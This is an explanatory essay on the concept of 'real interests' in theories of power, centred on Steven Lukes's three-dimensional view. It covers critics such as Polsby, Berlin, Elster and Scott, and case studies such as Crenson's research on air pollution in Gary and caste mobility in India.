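# Real Interests in Radical Theories of Power

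## What "real interests" means in the study of power

In political theory, a person's real interests are what is good for them, even where it differs from what they now say they want. The phrase entered the study of power chiefly through the social theorist Steven Lukes, who argued in a 1974 essay that power can shape people's wants so that they accept without complaint an arrangement that harms them. This claim requires some way to tell what is good for people apart from what they ask for, and critics have attacked every method that theorists have proposed.

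In the enlarged second edition of *Power*, Lukes (2005) takes an example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A woman in India does heavy labour at a brick kiln. Her employer never promotes women or teaches them the skills open to men. She regards this as natural and normal.

Her calm alone proves nothing, because subordinates might comply for many reasons. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly listed several. They may be resisting in secret, getting enough in return, or pursuing some other end, such as esteem, that ties them into the system. Force and inertia may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to rebel. Or they may not know their true interests, because someone has misled or silenced them or because they have never encountered another way of seeing things. Lukes thinks several of these usually hold at once, but only the last requires an idea of real interests. To apply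 it to the kiln worker, an observer would have to show that the arrangement is bad for her, that she would have wanted something else if not for what other people did or failed to do, and how those people brought about her acceptance.

### The 1974 definition

In Lukes's original definition, one party, A, exercises power over another, B, whenever A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. A and B may be persons, groups or institutions, and A need not intend the effect. The definition rests on the causal idea that A affects B, but people affect one another constantly, so a student of power has to pick out the effects that matter. Lukes picks out those that go against B's interests. Two investigators could therefore agree on every fact about the kiln, including the wages and the conversations, and still disagree about whether its owner exercises power over the worker, because they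 disagree about what is in her interests.

Lukes accepted this consequence and called power an essentially contested concept. This is the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for a concept whose users can never settle its correct use, because applying it requires value judgements.

Other theorists had defined power without reference to conflicting interests. The sociologist Talcott Parsons defined it as a capacity to make members of a collective meet obligations that serve the collective's goals, and Hannah Arendt defined it as the human ability to act in concert. Lukes replied that both definitions describe power *to* do things and leave out power *over* people, meaning one party's ability to constrain another's choices and so secure compliance. Arendt's definition does leave this out, since it makes tyranny the least powerful form of government.

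In 2005 Lukes called his earlier definition a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never exercise, and because the powerful can also advance other people's interests, as good teachers do. He had defined only domination, the kind of power that works against the interests of those subject to it. He also regretted writing as though each party had a single, unified set of interests.

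### Three views of power

On what Lukes calls the one-dimensional view, researchers identify who has power by observing who wins open decisions. The model for this approach is Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961). Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. He recorded whose proposals passed, whose failed and who vetoed what, then counted each participant's successes. Different people won in different fields, so he found no single ruling elite. On this view, people's interests are the policy preferences they reveal by taking part in politics. Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby defended this restriction. He argued that if analysts may assign "real" interests to a class, they can accuse it of false consciousness whenever it disagrees with them, and no evidence could ever prove them wrong.

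Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that a group can also win by keeping an issue off the agenda. Their two-dimensional view adds the "nondecision", a decision that stifles or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. They described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders deflected black residents' demands by making certain appointments and setting up task forces. On this view, interests also include grievances that people hold but cannot get heard. But the grievance must exist, and if a researcher can find none, Bachrach and Baratz say the researcher should presume that everyone agrees.

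Lukes's three-dimensional view drops that presumption. Power may prevent people from having grievances at all, by shaping what they perceive, believe and want. They accept their place because they can imagine no alternative to it, or think it unchangeable, or value it as ordained by God. Lukes calls the conflict in such cases latent, assuming that it would break out if the people subject to power became aware of their interests.

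The blog essay *Lukes on power* objects to the word "dimensions" because it suggests three quantities that vary independently, and describes them instead as tools in a toolkit. The objection seems fair, but the argument doesn't depend on the word. Each view rests on a different conception of interests, and that difference does matter to the argument. Lukes gave these conceptions political names, "extremely crudely", as he admitted.

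| View of power | Conception of interests | Wants that count | The contented kiln worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional: winning open decisions | Liberal | Preferences that people act on in politics | No power in sight, unless she joins a dispute and loses |
| Two-dimensional: keeping issues off the agenda | Reformist | Also wants that people conceal or cannot get heard | Power, if she does have a complaint and someone stifles it |
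| Three-dimensional: shaping wants | Radical | What people would want if they were able to make the choice | Possibly power, even if she has no complaint at all |

The radical conception that Lukes set out in 1974 still defines interests by wants. Unlike its rivals, it uses the wants people would have, which Lukes proposed to discover by asking what they would choose if they were free of the other party's power.

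### Why the word already takes sides

According to Lukes, telling people that something is in their interests implies that they have a prima facie claim to it, which stands until someone gives a better reason against it. If a council shows that a bypass is in the villagers' interests, an opponent can point to the cost, or to the farmer whose land the road would cross, but cannot dismiss the villagers' interests as irrelevant.

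Connolly (1972), in *On 'Interests' in Politics*, traced this force to the link between wanting something and judging it good. A person's wanting something is a first reason, though not a conclusive one, to judge it good. Every serious definition of interests refers somewhere to people's wants, preferences or purposes, so talking about interests brings that link into politics. The choice of definition therefore has moral effects. A definition that counts only wants formed under certain conditions gives those wants weight in moral argument and turns attention away from the rest. Connolly observed that political scientists had mostly preferred to debate which definition was more "operational", leaving the moral stakes in the background.

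The objection applies to the liberal conception as much as to the radical one. If only expressed preferences count, the kiln's refusal to train women gives the contented worker no claim on anybody. That is a moral judgment, even if the researcher thought he was only choosing a method. The radical conception runs the opposite risk, because it credits her with a claim she has not made and somebody else will have to make it for her.

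### Three senses of interest

The chapters that Lukes added in 2005 sort interests differently, and wants no longer define all of them.

Interests may simply be **preferences**, by which Lukes means settled dispositions to choose one state of affairs over another, rather than passing whims. People reveal overt preferences in what they buy or how they vote. Covert preferences are half-formed grievances and hopes that people do not voice, or that nobody hears, because the political agenda or the surrounding culture excludes them. This sense of interests rests on Jeremy Bentham's view that everyone is the best judge of their own interests.

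A different approach takes interests to be **the conditions of any worthwhile life**, the things people generally need to live well by their own standards. Lukes's examples include health, adequate food, shelter, bodily integrity and an unpolluted environment. John Rawls's "primary goods" and the "capabilities" of Amartya Sen and Nussbaum are attempts to list these conditions, though how much of any list holds across all cultures remains open. These welfare interests do not depend on preference, so whatever ruins a person's health is against their interests in this sense, even if they seek it out.

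An example from Sen shows why such a standard is attractive. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed widows and widowers. Women were markedly more deprived in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5 per cent of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, against 48.5 per cent of the widowers. None of the widows described their health as "indifferent", while 45.6 per cent of the widowers did. What people report about their health is not quite the same as what they want, and some widows may have had reasons to keep quiet in front of an interviewer. Even so, anyone relying on self-reports alone would have concluded that the widowers were the ones in need.

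Lukes's remaining sense covers **the content of a worthwhile life**, meaning the long-term aims around which people build their lives and the judgements by which they rank their own desires. Here too, people can prefer a life that goes against what they may themselves recognise as their well-being, as when a man drinks every evening and wishes he did not want to. What makes a life worthwhile is an old ethical dispute, which Lukes does not try to settle.

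A person's interests in these different senses can conflict. Some fundamentalist Christians refuse life-saving treatment because they believe that it violates God's will and would damn them. Their welfare interest in staying alive conflicts with the life they judge worth living. Lukes ranks no sense above the others and allows that domination may damage interests in any of them. This makes his later account flexible, but a statement about someone's "real interests" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies the sense.

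### Counterfactuals, false consciousness and paternalism

A **counterfactual** is a claim about what would have happened, or what someone would have wanted, if things had been different. For example, if the bus had come on time, she would have caught her train. Lukes points out that every attribution of power, including Dahl's, contains a counterfactual, because it implies that B would have acted or thought differently but for A. Open conflict makes the counterfactual easy to establish. When a tenant demands repairs and the landlord gets his way, we already know what the tenant wanted. When people do not object, the researcher has to find indirect evidence of what they would have wanted and identify the mechanism that stopped them from wanting it. *Lukes on power* argues that the book says too little about mechanisms and is closer to an analysis of the word "power" than to a sociology of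 how some groups come to hold it. This complaint is more serious than the one about dimensions, because Lukes's theory needs a mechanism in every case.

**False consciousness** is a mistaken belief about one's own situation or interests that helps to keep one dominated. For example, a shop assistant might wrongly believe that her contract forbids staff to compare wages, so she never learns that her employer pays her less than the man beside her and never asks for more. The term comes from Marxism, where party officials and theorists often applied it to workers with great confidence, and it still offends people. The political scientist Colin Hay complained in 1997 that it treats people as dupes and puts the academic in an ivory tower above them. Lukes keeps the term but uses it for a power to mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation and making arrangements that people could change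 look like facts of nature. The shop assistant can check her belief by reading her contract, but it is much harder to say that someone is mistaken about what is worth wanting.

**Paternalism**, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* analyzes it, is interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only in the belief that it will benefit them. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example. A "weak" paternalist would overrule only a rider's choice of means, such as riding without a helmet despite caring more about safety than convenience. A "strong" paternalist would also overrule a rider who values the wind in his hair more than his safety. Claims about real interests similarly range from correcting a person's factual beliefs to correcting their values.

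A claim about someone's real interests is not in itself paternalism, because believing it interferes with nobody. One can believe that a rider would be better off in a helmet and still oppose a law requiring one. Lukes therefore has good reason to deny that the idea of real interests is inherently paternalist. But such a claim does provide a prima facie justification for interfering, which someone who wants to interfere can use as the first step of an argument.

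### The five positions

The kiln worker still says that she is content. Five views of her real interests differ on whether anything other than her present wants can settle what is in her interests, and on who would be entitled to say so. Lukes argued in 1974 that her real interests are what she would choose if she were free of the power that others hold over her. Liberals go by her stated wants. Objectivists hold that some things, such as health, are in her interests whether she wants them or not. Relativists answer that every such standard belongs to some moral outlook. By 2005 Lukes had based his argument mainly on autonomy, holding that domination makes people less free to live as their own nature and judgement dictate.

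## Lukes's 1974 view: what people would choose if free of another's power

In 1974 Lukes left it to B to identify B's real interests by "exercising choice under conditions of relative autonomy" and, in particular, independently of A's power. He gave democratic participation as an example of such conditions. So neither the employer's opinion nor a visiting professor's settles what the kiln worker's real interests are.

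The word "relative" makes the condition easier to meet, because Lukes sets aside only the power under investigation. Nobody chooses free of all influence. The kiln worker learned her language, religion and idea of a fair wage from other people, and she would have learned some version of them under any arrangement. But people do sometimes escape a particular employer, church or party, and a researcher can then look at what they choose.

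The view's main strength is that it lets an investigator say that a contented person is dominated without relying on a list of goods that she might reject. The claim can also turn out to be false. If the worker would still carry bricks and leave the skilled jobs to men once her employer had no hold over her, then the arrangement doesn't harm her real interests, and on the 1974 definition it is not an exercise of power over her. Polsby had complained that no evidence could ever count against a claim about real interests, but evidence that she would make this choice would count against it, if anyone could get it.

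Lukes left part of the test unfinished. He admitted in a note that his argument called for a sustained discussion of autonomy and its conditions, and he referred readers to an earlier book. Without that discussion, it is unclear how the test applies to persuasion. Suppose the kiln owner convinces the worker, with honest figures, that training women would bankrupt him. Lukes answered "yes and no" to the question of whether rational persuasion is a form of power. The owner has caused her to think something she would not otherwise have thought, but she has accepted his reasons for herself, so the reasons seem responsible for the change rather than the owner. Lukes saw no way to resolve this, so his test does not settle whether agreement reached through rational persuasion, a very common kind of influence, is independent of the persuader's power.

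The political scientist R. A. Young objected in 1978 that people free of anyone's power may still act against their interests, whereas Lukes seemed to imply that only power could make them do so. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (1981), an article on Lukes's theory, replies that Young misread him. On Lukes's view, people can freely act against their interests, but every interest they have comes down to something they would autonomously prefer. A man free of anyone's power may gamble away his savings even though he would prefer to keep them. This reply preserves Lukes's definition but makes interests harder to study, because researchers mostly see what people do, and even a free person's behaviour may be a poor guide to what he prefers.

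### Connolly's test

*Must Radicals be Marxists?* quotes Connolly's definition, on which policy x is more in a person's interests than policy y if, having experienced the results of both, he would choose x's results for himself. Lukes cited this definition as close to his own, since he too tied real interests to choice. But Connolly's test corrects for ignorance of the alternative, while Lukes's corrects for somebody else's power over the choice.

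A steelworker who has lived for ten years in a smoky town and ten in a clean one meets Connolly's condition, but if he depends on the mill for his wages and his house, his choice between them may still fail Lukes's. His daughter, who owes the mill nothing but has never breathed clean air, may meet Lukes's condition but fails Connolly's. Connolly also counts only what a person would choose "for himself", so if the steelworker would accept the smoke on his own account and wants clean air only for his daughter's sake, the definition doesn't make clean air one of his interests.

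Connolly requires people to be acquainted with only two outcomes, whereas the "perfect-knowledge approach" described in Schubert Ogden's notes on the philosopher Raymond Geuss defines true interests by what people would want if they knew everything relevant. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* finds an idea like Connolly's in an earlier essay by Lukes and compares it to John Stuart Mill's way of ranking pleasures in *Utilitarianism*, which is to ask competent people who have experienced both kinds. Mill's version has the practical advantage that, if the person in question cannot try both lives, an investigator can ask others who have, provided they are enough like him.

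When Lukes applied his test to air pollution, he said that citizens would prefer not to be poisoned if they had the choice "and fuller information". He therefore corrected for both lack of choice and lack of information. That seems right, because a free choice made in ignorance is weak evidence of anyone's interests. But a researcher must then find people who are outside A's power and also know what the alternative is like.

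### Overriding people for their own good

Suppose a mill owner closes the only bar in town over his workers' protests, but the workers would choose to close it if they were free of his power. Lukes asked whether A can exercise power over B in B's real interests in this way, and considered two answers.

One view is that the owner exercises power only in the short term, while his wants and the workers' conflict. If and when the workers recognise that the closure was in their real interests, the power relation ends, so Lukes calls such power "self-annihilating". He acknowledges that this view looks like a paternalist licence for tyranny, since any tyrant can claim that his subjects will one day agree he acted in their interests.

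The other answer starts from the workers' real interest in their own autonomy. If all or most control over people who object violates their autonomy, then the owner's closure cannot be in the workers' real interests, even if it makes them sober. Lukes calls this an anarchist defence against tyranny, but it also turns all or most influence into power. A lifeguard who drags a protesting swimmer out of a dangerous current would be exercising power over him in the same sense as the mill owner over the workers.

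Lukes was attracted by the second answer but inclined to the first. He thought he could remove the first answer's dangers by insisting that real interests be identified empirically. The workers would have to endorse the closure while choosing independently of the owner's power, so gratitude he had drilled into them would not count.

This is a safeguard, but it can be tested only after the fact. On the day the bar closes, the workers haven't yet recognised the closure as being in their interests, and they can hardly choose independently of the owner while he is enforcing it. The owner can only predict what they will come to think. Lukes's condition is therefore more useful for judging a tyrant's actions afterwards than for preventing them. The first answer also fits poorly with the 1974 definition. If the closure serves the workers' real interests, by that definition the owner was never exercising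 power over them. Lukes can call it short-term power only by counting, for the time being, the interests the workers themselves say they have.

### What an analyst has to show

The counterfactual and the mechanism, which an analyst must supply when nobody objects, are each harder to establish than they look.

Asking what B would have done without A gives the wrong answer when A and another cause were each sufficient. If a steel company and a party machine could each on its own have kept air pollution off a town's agenda, removing the company changes nothing, even though both were at work. Lukes therefore asks what B would have done without A *and* without any other sufficient cause. He calls A's power "operative" in such cases and "effective" when A alone makes the difference. The wider question is logically sound, but the more causes the analyst removes, the less the imagined town resembles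 any real town a researcher could study.

A can exercise power by doing nothing, or without knowing the effects. Lukes argues that inaction can have definite consequences if we can say what the missing act would have caused. Ignorance is a defence only when A could not have found out. A drug company that markets a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists didn't know of the danger, because they could have investigated. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. When A is an organisation, the analyst must assume that its members could have combined to act differently.

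These rules follow from Lukes's purpose in identifying power, which is to assign responsibility to agents who could have acted differently. Where no one could have, he speaks of structural determination rather than power. Pluralists doubted that anyone could study what did not happen, and Lukes responded by attempting such a study in his book.

### Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He showed that differences in pollution levels and in the social make-up of the population could not explain this by themselves. He also compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962.

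Crenson's explanation was that U.S. Steel dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organisation. U.S. Steel had built Gary and made it prosperous. For a long time nobody raised the pollution issue, because people anticipated the company's reaction. When activists did raise it, executives agreed that the smoke was terrible but did nothing for or against a law. "If only there had been a fight," one activist said, "then something might have been accomplished!" The issue eventually emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act. Even then, according to Crenson, the company influenced the ordinance's contents without taking any action.

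To see whether this held more widely, Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and was also less likely to become one where industry stayed silent. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, since clean air gives a party few specific favours to hand out. But where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party made pollution more likely to become an issue, because the party could use it to bargain for industry's influence. Crenson also found that leaders tended to ignore dirty air where business development was a local concern.

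Lukes thought the study showed both what people would choose if this kind of power were weaker and how the power worked. In East Chicago, where it was weaker, similar people did choose cleaner air. In Gary, U.S. Steel's reputation and silence had kept air pollution off the political agenda. Lukes also acknowledged that Gary was an unusually easy case, because hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned, and it is more than plausible that informed people would prefer not to be.

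Lukes concluded that Crenson had offered "highly plausible hypotheses" with only weak support. He reported that Crenson's highest correlation was 0.61 and that most fell between 0.20 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.40 means that one measure accounts statistically for 16 per cent of the variation in the other. The comparison of Gary and East Chicago can't compensate for the weak correlations, because the cities differed in their parties as well as their employers. The political scientist Kenneth Newton suggested that some forms of city government might simply be bad at handling air pollution, an explanation that Crenson's interest in reputations and motives could lead him to overlook.

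Another difficulty is that Gary had anti-pollution activists, so some of its residents had a grievance and could not get a hearing. The two-dimensional view already covers such cases, and Lukes placed the study on the border between the second and third views. Crenson did suggest that local institutions could influence "what people choose to care about". But he made no claim about real interests, and his comparison is much stronger evidence for the absence of a political issue than for the absence of a want. It supports the claim that a company can keep a city quiet without taking any action, but leaves open whether U.S. Steel also stopped the quieter residents from wanting clean air.

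### The assumption about jobs

Lukes said of Gary that people would rather not be poisoned, assuming that pollution control did not mean unemployment. If it did, a steelworker who kept quiet about the smoke may have decided that his wages mattered more to him than his health. His silence would then reflect a decision about his interests and would not show that anyone had prevented him from seeing them.

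The comparison with East Chicago cannot remove this doubt. The city had several steel companies, which makes it useful for testing U.S. Steel's power, but also meant it had less to lose if one of them left. So the comparison does not separate the effect of power from the effect of the lower economic risk of pursuing clean air.

Gary's officials did fear losing the mill, at least in later years. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, examined why the city did so little about water pollution under Richard Hatcher, a reforming mayor elected in 1967. Officials tacitly feared that pressure would drive U.S. Steel away and seriously injure the economy. Greer thought this fear had some objective basis, because the cost of pollution controls often played a part in decisions to phase out older mills, and he estimated that cleaning up the Gary Works' water might cost several hundred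 million dollars. Officials also failed to act because, among other reasons, they did not know what was happening to the river and there was little local demand for change. Water pollution is an imperfect parallel to air pollution, since currents carried the mill's waste away from Gary's own water supply and towards Chicago's. Residents could not avoid air pollution, and Hatcher's administration made a serious effort to reduce it, with moderate success.

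Companies could also use the fear. Carl Weigand, acting chief of air pollution control in the same region, complained in 1969 that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move. Officials would then not enforce the pollution rules, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018).

This complicates the doubt about jobs, because the threat to leave may itself be the power in question. If U.S. Steel could have afforded clean furnaces but let people believe otherwise, the steelworker's choice of wages over his health was not independent of its power, and his silence is weak evidence of his real interests. If the mill would have had to close, the company could not have acted differently in the relevant way, and by Lukes's own rule the case moves towards structural determination. To decide between these,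 a researcher would need to know what controls would have cost in the 1950s and what the company could bear, which Crenson's comparison of political outcomes does not show.

In the 2005 edition, Lukes wrote that if steelworkers must choose between clean air and employment, their real or best interest is to make the two compatible, which would require pollution controls throughout the United States so that no community was at a disadvantage. This is a sensible answer to the workers' problem, but it changes the counterfactual considerably. The original question was what Gary would have done without U.S. Steel's power over it, whereas his answer depends on different laws for every other steel town in the country.

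### Behaviour when control relaxes

Most cases are harder to judge than the Gary case. Lukes asks whether we can assume that victims of injustice would strive for equality if nobody's power prevented them, or whether we would only be projecting our own values onto them. He thinks evidence can help, though it has to be indirect.

Some evidence of what people would choose comes from periods that the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci treated as abnormal. Gramsci thought that a subordinate group might profess ideas borrowed from another group in normal times, yet show a different outlook in occasional flashes of independent action. Lukes doubted that a whole group has "its own" conception of the world, but he accepted the suggestion to watch what people do when the apparatus of power weakens. Gramsci's example was the Church, which suffered incalculable losses when the French Revolution broke its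 continuous contact with believers. Lukes added the example of how Czechs reacted in 1968, when Czechoslovakia's communist government loosened its controls before the Soviet-led invasion.

The French example is weaker. The revolutionaries broke the Church's hold by force, so a Frenchman who stopped attending Mass in 1793 hardly made that choice free of their power. A belief that needs regular teaching to survive also isn't necessarily imposed. If it were, most of what people learn at school would be suspect. The Czech example is better evidence that an outward consensus was false. But people who speak up as soon as censorship eases may have privately held the same opinions all along, which would mean the regime had controlled what they said without changing what they wanted.

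### Caste

Lukes also looked for evidence in how people respond in normal times when they see a chance to leave a subordinate position. The caste system seemed a good test, because outsiders often took it for a hierarchy that even its lowest members accepted. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes frequently adopted the customs, rites and beliefs of the Brahmins, the priestly caste at the top, and gave up meat and alcohol. Through this process, which Srinivas called "Sanskritization", a caste could rise within a generation or two, usually after it had gained some wealth.

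One objection is that people who try to rise within the caste system have accepted its ranking. Lukes replied that caste doctrine treats a person's position as hereditary and unchangeable, and in theory forbids low castes to adopt the Brahmins' way of life. Those who adopted it were therefore acting against the values they were supposed to share. His reply shows that many people did not accept their own place, but not that they rejected the ranking of castes. A group that has just risen may be keen to keep others below it.

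For evidence about the ranking itself, Lukes turned to voting and religious conversion. In a village that the political scientist A. H. Somjee studied over five successive council elections, respect for age, the cohesion of caste and kin groups and the importance of family status gradually declined. At various times, large numbers of Untouchables, who were at the bottom of the caste system, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered hope of escape from caste discrimination. In the best-known case, B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion of Untouchables to Buddhism in 1956. Caste lines persisted among Christians and Muslims, so some converts found less equality than they had hoped for, but equality was still what they were seeking.

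Mass conversion is the strongest of these cases, because the converts gave up the religion that justified their position instead of seeking a better place in it. Lukes took such evidence to support the claim that power had led people to internalise their low status, but it may equally suggest that many never had. Ambedkar had publicly declared twenty years before the conversion that he could not accept Hinduism and keep his self-respect, so his grievance was not latent. The more readily people abandon an order when they get the chance, the stronger the evidence that they were not content with it, and the weaker the evidence that it had shaped their wants.

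Lukes mentioned the case that best fits the third dimension only in 2005, when he said he might have used it to support his earlier view. Nussbaum had described women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members soon stopped regarding traditions of deference as good. The women's judgements seem to have changed, not just their willingness to voice them. But a development group influences its members too, and Lukes accepted that the evidence is compelling only if an investigator can show that no other pressure produced the new opinions.

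Lukes wrote in 1974 that evidence of this sort could, by the nature of the case, only support, not prove, a claim about what people would otherwise have done. He also insisted that the difficulty of proving an exercise of power doesn't show that there was none. That is correct, but an analyst who has only indirect evidence still isn't justified in treating domination as established.

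## The liberal view: people's own stated wants are the standard

On the liberal view, the kiln worker's interests are the preferences she states or acts on now. If she says she is content to carry bricks, nobody else is in a position to say that the arrangement harms her. Two arguments support this view, and a person can accept either without the other. One concerns what a researcher can know about other people's interests, and the other concerns how people ought to treat each other.

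### The argument from evidence

Polsby objected to studying what had not happened in a town, because countless things do not happen in any town. A town without a clean-air law may also lack a tram line and a dog tax. In a passage that Lukes quotes, he allowed researchers to study only those missing outcomes that many residents had wanted. He ruled out outcomes that only outside observers thought important, because the observers' own preferences would prejudice the results. The same worry lies behind his complaint that no evidence could ever refute a charge of false consciousness.

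Some Marxists did make claims of this kind. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács held that the true consciousness of a class consists of the rational reactions that a theorist can "impute" to its position in the economy. He said this consciousness was neither the sum nor the average of what its members think, so no survey of workers could count against a theorist's account of it. Lukes rejects this approach because it infers people's interests from their social roles. Polsby's objection succeeds against Lukács, but Lukes had at least said what evidence would prove him wrong.

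The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger argued that when people don't make the demands a theory predicts, even careful analysts have no way to tell whether power has kept them quiet or the theory is wrong. Suppose a theory says that people who breathe filthy air will demand a remedy if left to themselves, and the residents of some town demand nothing. The theorist concludes that somebody's power has kept them quiet, but they would be just as quiet if they cared less about the air than the theorist supposed.

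Lukes replies to both critics that an exercise of power isn't ruled out just because it is hard to prove. But this gives no reason to believe in hidden power in any particular town. To answer Wolfinger, a researcher needs evidence of the mechanism that doesn't depend on the residents' silence, such as a letter in which the mill's owner tells the local editor to drop a story about smoke. If a thorough search finds no such evidence, the theory about what residents want starts to look wrong.

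Wolfinger's problem also affects his own side. A researcher who treats silence as contentment is also relying on a theory, that people with grievances voice them. When people say nothing, either they are content or that theory is wrong. Stated wants are easier to observe than hypothetical ones, which is a good reason to be cautious about hidden interests. But observing a want more accurately does not show that satisfying it is good for the person who has it, so the argument from evidence does not establish that stated wants are the right standard.

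### The moral argument

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known moral warning in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He described how the idea of freedom as self-mastery can justify coercion. Someone first divides a person into a "real" self, which is rational and far-sighted, and an everyday self that follows its impulses. He then claims to know what the real self wants, perhaps because he identifies it with a nation, a class or a church. He can now force people to do what they object to and tell them they have chosen it.

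Berlin accepted that coercion can sometimes benefit the person coerced, but he objected to the claim that the benefit stops it from being coercion. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what people would choose if they were wiser with what they choose now.

Berlin's warning came sixteen years before Lukes's essay, but it applies well to the 1974 definition. On that definition, an official who overrides the kiln worker in her real interests is not exercising power over her, except in the "short-term" sense that Lukes added. On the corrected 2005 definition, the official is exercising power over her whether or not it does her good, and he has to justify it.

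Hay's complaint that Lukes treats people as dupes is more about insult than about force, since an academic can look down on people without interfering in their lives. McCoy (2014), in *"False Consciousness" and Democracy*, thinks such objections center on a question asked by the philosopher Michael Rosen: what entitles these observers to think they know better than the person concerned? McCoy thinks the fault is especially serious in a democracy, where citizens expect others to take their disagreements seriously. Someone who diagnoses false consciousness can treat an opponent's argument as a symptom instead of replying to it.

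Lukes concedes that his theory needs a standpoint outside the people it describes, because nobody can say that power has distorted a belief without judging the belief. But he denies that this is condescending, because he thinks everyone is open to self-deception, wishful thinking and other failures of reasoning, which professional publicists exploit for a living. He also doesn't think that power ever misleads people about everything. He quotes the feminist philosopher Susan Bordo on women who diet or have cosmetic surgery. Many of them know exactly what a sexist culture rewards, and their happiness and economic security may depend on meeting its demands.

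This makes the theory much less insulting but also weakens it somewhat. A woman who diets because she knows that employers prefer thin women is making a reasonable choice in bad circumstances, and on that point she isn't a victim of false consciousness. Lukes uses such cases to show that people can combine illusions with clear-sighted calculation. But the more of their behaviour the calculation explains, the less reason we have to think that power has shaped their wants.

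### When officials act on the claim

Lukes denies that claims about real interests are inherently paternalist. This is convincing when the person making the claim is a professor who only writes about the kiln, but less clearly so when it is an official with the power to change things there.

Suppose a labour inspector decides that learning skilled work is in the kiln worker's real interest. He could pay for a course that she is free to ignore. He could forbid the owner to exclude women from the skilled jobs, which coerces the owner but leaves her free to choose. Or he could ban women from carrying bricks, so that she has to take the course or leave. Only the ban on carrying bricks overrides her choice, and Lukes can say that this needs a justification beyond the claim about her real interests.

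But the claim still gives the inspector a prima facie justification for the ban. Normally the woman's objection would weigh against it, but the inspector has already concluded that her wants are a product of the owner's power, so he may take her refusal as further evidence of that power. This is the circular reasoning that Polsby complained of. It produces bad theory, and when an inspector uses it to enforce a legal ban at the kiln, it could also cost the woman her wages.

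The distinction between ascribing an interest and imposing it is therefore sound, but it won't protect her unless officials also accept some rule about her objections. For example, the rule might let them add to her options but not take away one she is using. The liberal view includes such a rule, which is its main moral attraction.

The liberal view also has a moral drawback. If an inspector does nothing because the worker is content, the owner's rule excluding women from skilled jobs stays in force. He can say that the rule wrongs any woman who wants a skilled job, but perhaps no woman at this kiln wants one. Whether the worker's contentment is a good reason to leave the arrangement alone depends partly on whether the arrangement produced it.

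### Mill on wives

The liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that domination could make people want what suited those who dominated them. Lukes quotes at length from *The Subjection of Women* (1869), in which Mill argued that other masters relied on fear, but a husband wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one". Mill said men had therefore used the whole of education to teach women that their nature was to submit and to live for others.

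According to Mill, women were attracted to men, and a wife depended on her husband for every privilege and pleasure and could generally gain social standing only through him. He thought it would therefore be a miracle if being attractive to men had not become the guiding aim of girls' education. Men could then hold women in subjection by presenting meekness and submissiveness as an essential part of being attractive.

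The explanation is plausible, but it covers two kinds of woman. One has come to believe that submission is her nature, so her stated wants are poor evidence of what is good for her. The other submits because her husband controls the money, and would behave differently if she had her own. A liberal can easily recognise the second woman's complaint once she can safely make it. Mill described women's situation as one of "bribery and intimidation combined", which suggests that many were like the second woman, and he noted that a growing number were aware of their subjection.

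### Elster's doubt

People may also come to want less without anyone teaching them to. The social theorist Jon Elster studied **adaptive preferences**, wants that people form by adjusting to a restricted set of options. He modeled them on the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and comes to believe they are sour. The fox changes his mind without noticing, as a way of relieving his frustration. It is often sensible to stop wanting what one cannot have, and a Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train himself to do so. Elster called a want autonomous only if the person controls the process that formed it, or at least is not driven by a process he does not identify with.

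Lukes had written in 1974 that the supreme exercise of power might be to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster considered two ways this might explain why subjects are resigned. One is that their resignation benefits the rulers, but that benefit explains the resignation only if someone can show how it helps keep the resignation going. The other is that rulers deliberately produce resignation. Elster thought this implausible because he believed such states of mind are "essentially by-products", meaning that trying to bring them about prevents them, much as trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake.

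Lukes sees no reason to think that resignation is a state of this kind. He adds that power can shape desires without anyone intending it, and that the feedback mechanisms Elster asks for may exist. His first point seems right. The insomniac fails because he is watching himself try, but a priest who teaches villagers to accept their lot is working on other people, who may never see his teaching as an attempt to make them resigned. But Lukes says only that feedback mechanisms may exist. Elster's demand for an explanation still stands, because a landlord can benefit from his tenants' low hopes without having caused them.

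Even if Elster were right about rulers, his argument would not save the liberal view. Nussbaum described an Indian woman who had no sense that anyone was wronging her, though her alcoholic husband beat her and squandered money. If she unconsciously lowered her expectations to make life bearable, then perhaps nobody exercised power by shaping her wants. But her failure to complain would still be weak evidence that the marriage was good for her.

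### Scott's silent resisters

The political scientist James Scott thought that observers had greatly overestimated how far subordinates accept their position. His *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) opens with an Ethiopian proverb: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." In the book he compared how slaves, serfs, untouchables and peasants behaved in front of their masters with what they said among themselves. He called the deferential public performance the "public transcript". In slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings he found a "hidden transcript" of mockery, songs about bandit heroes and hopes of revenge.

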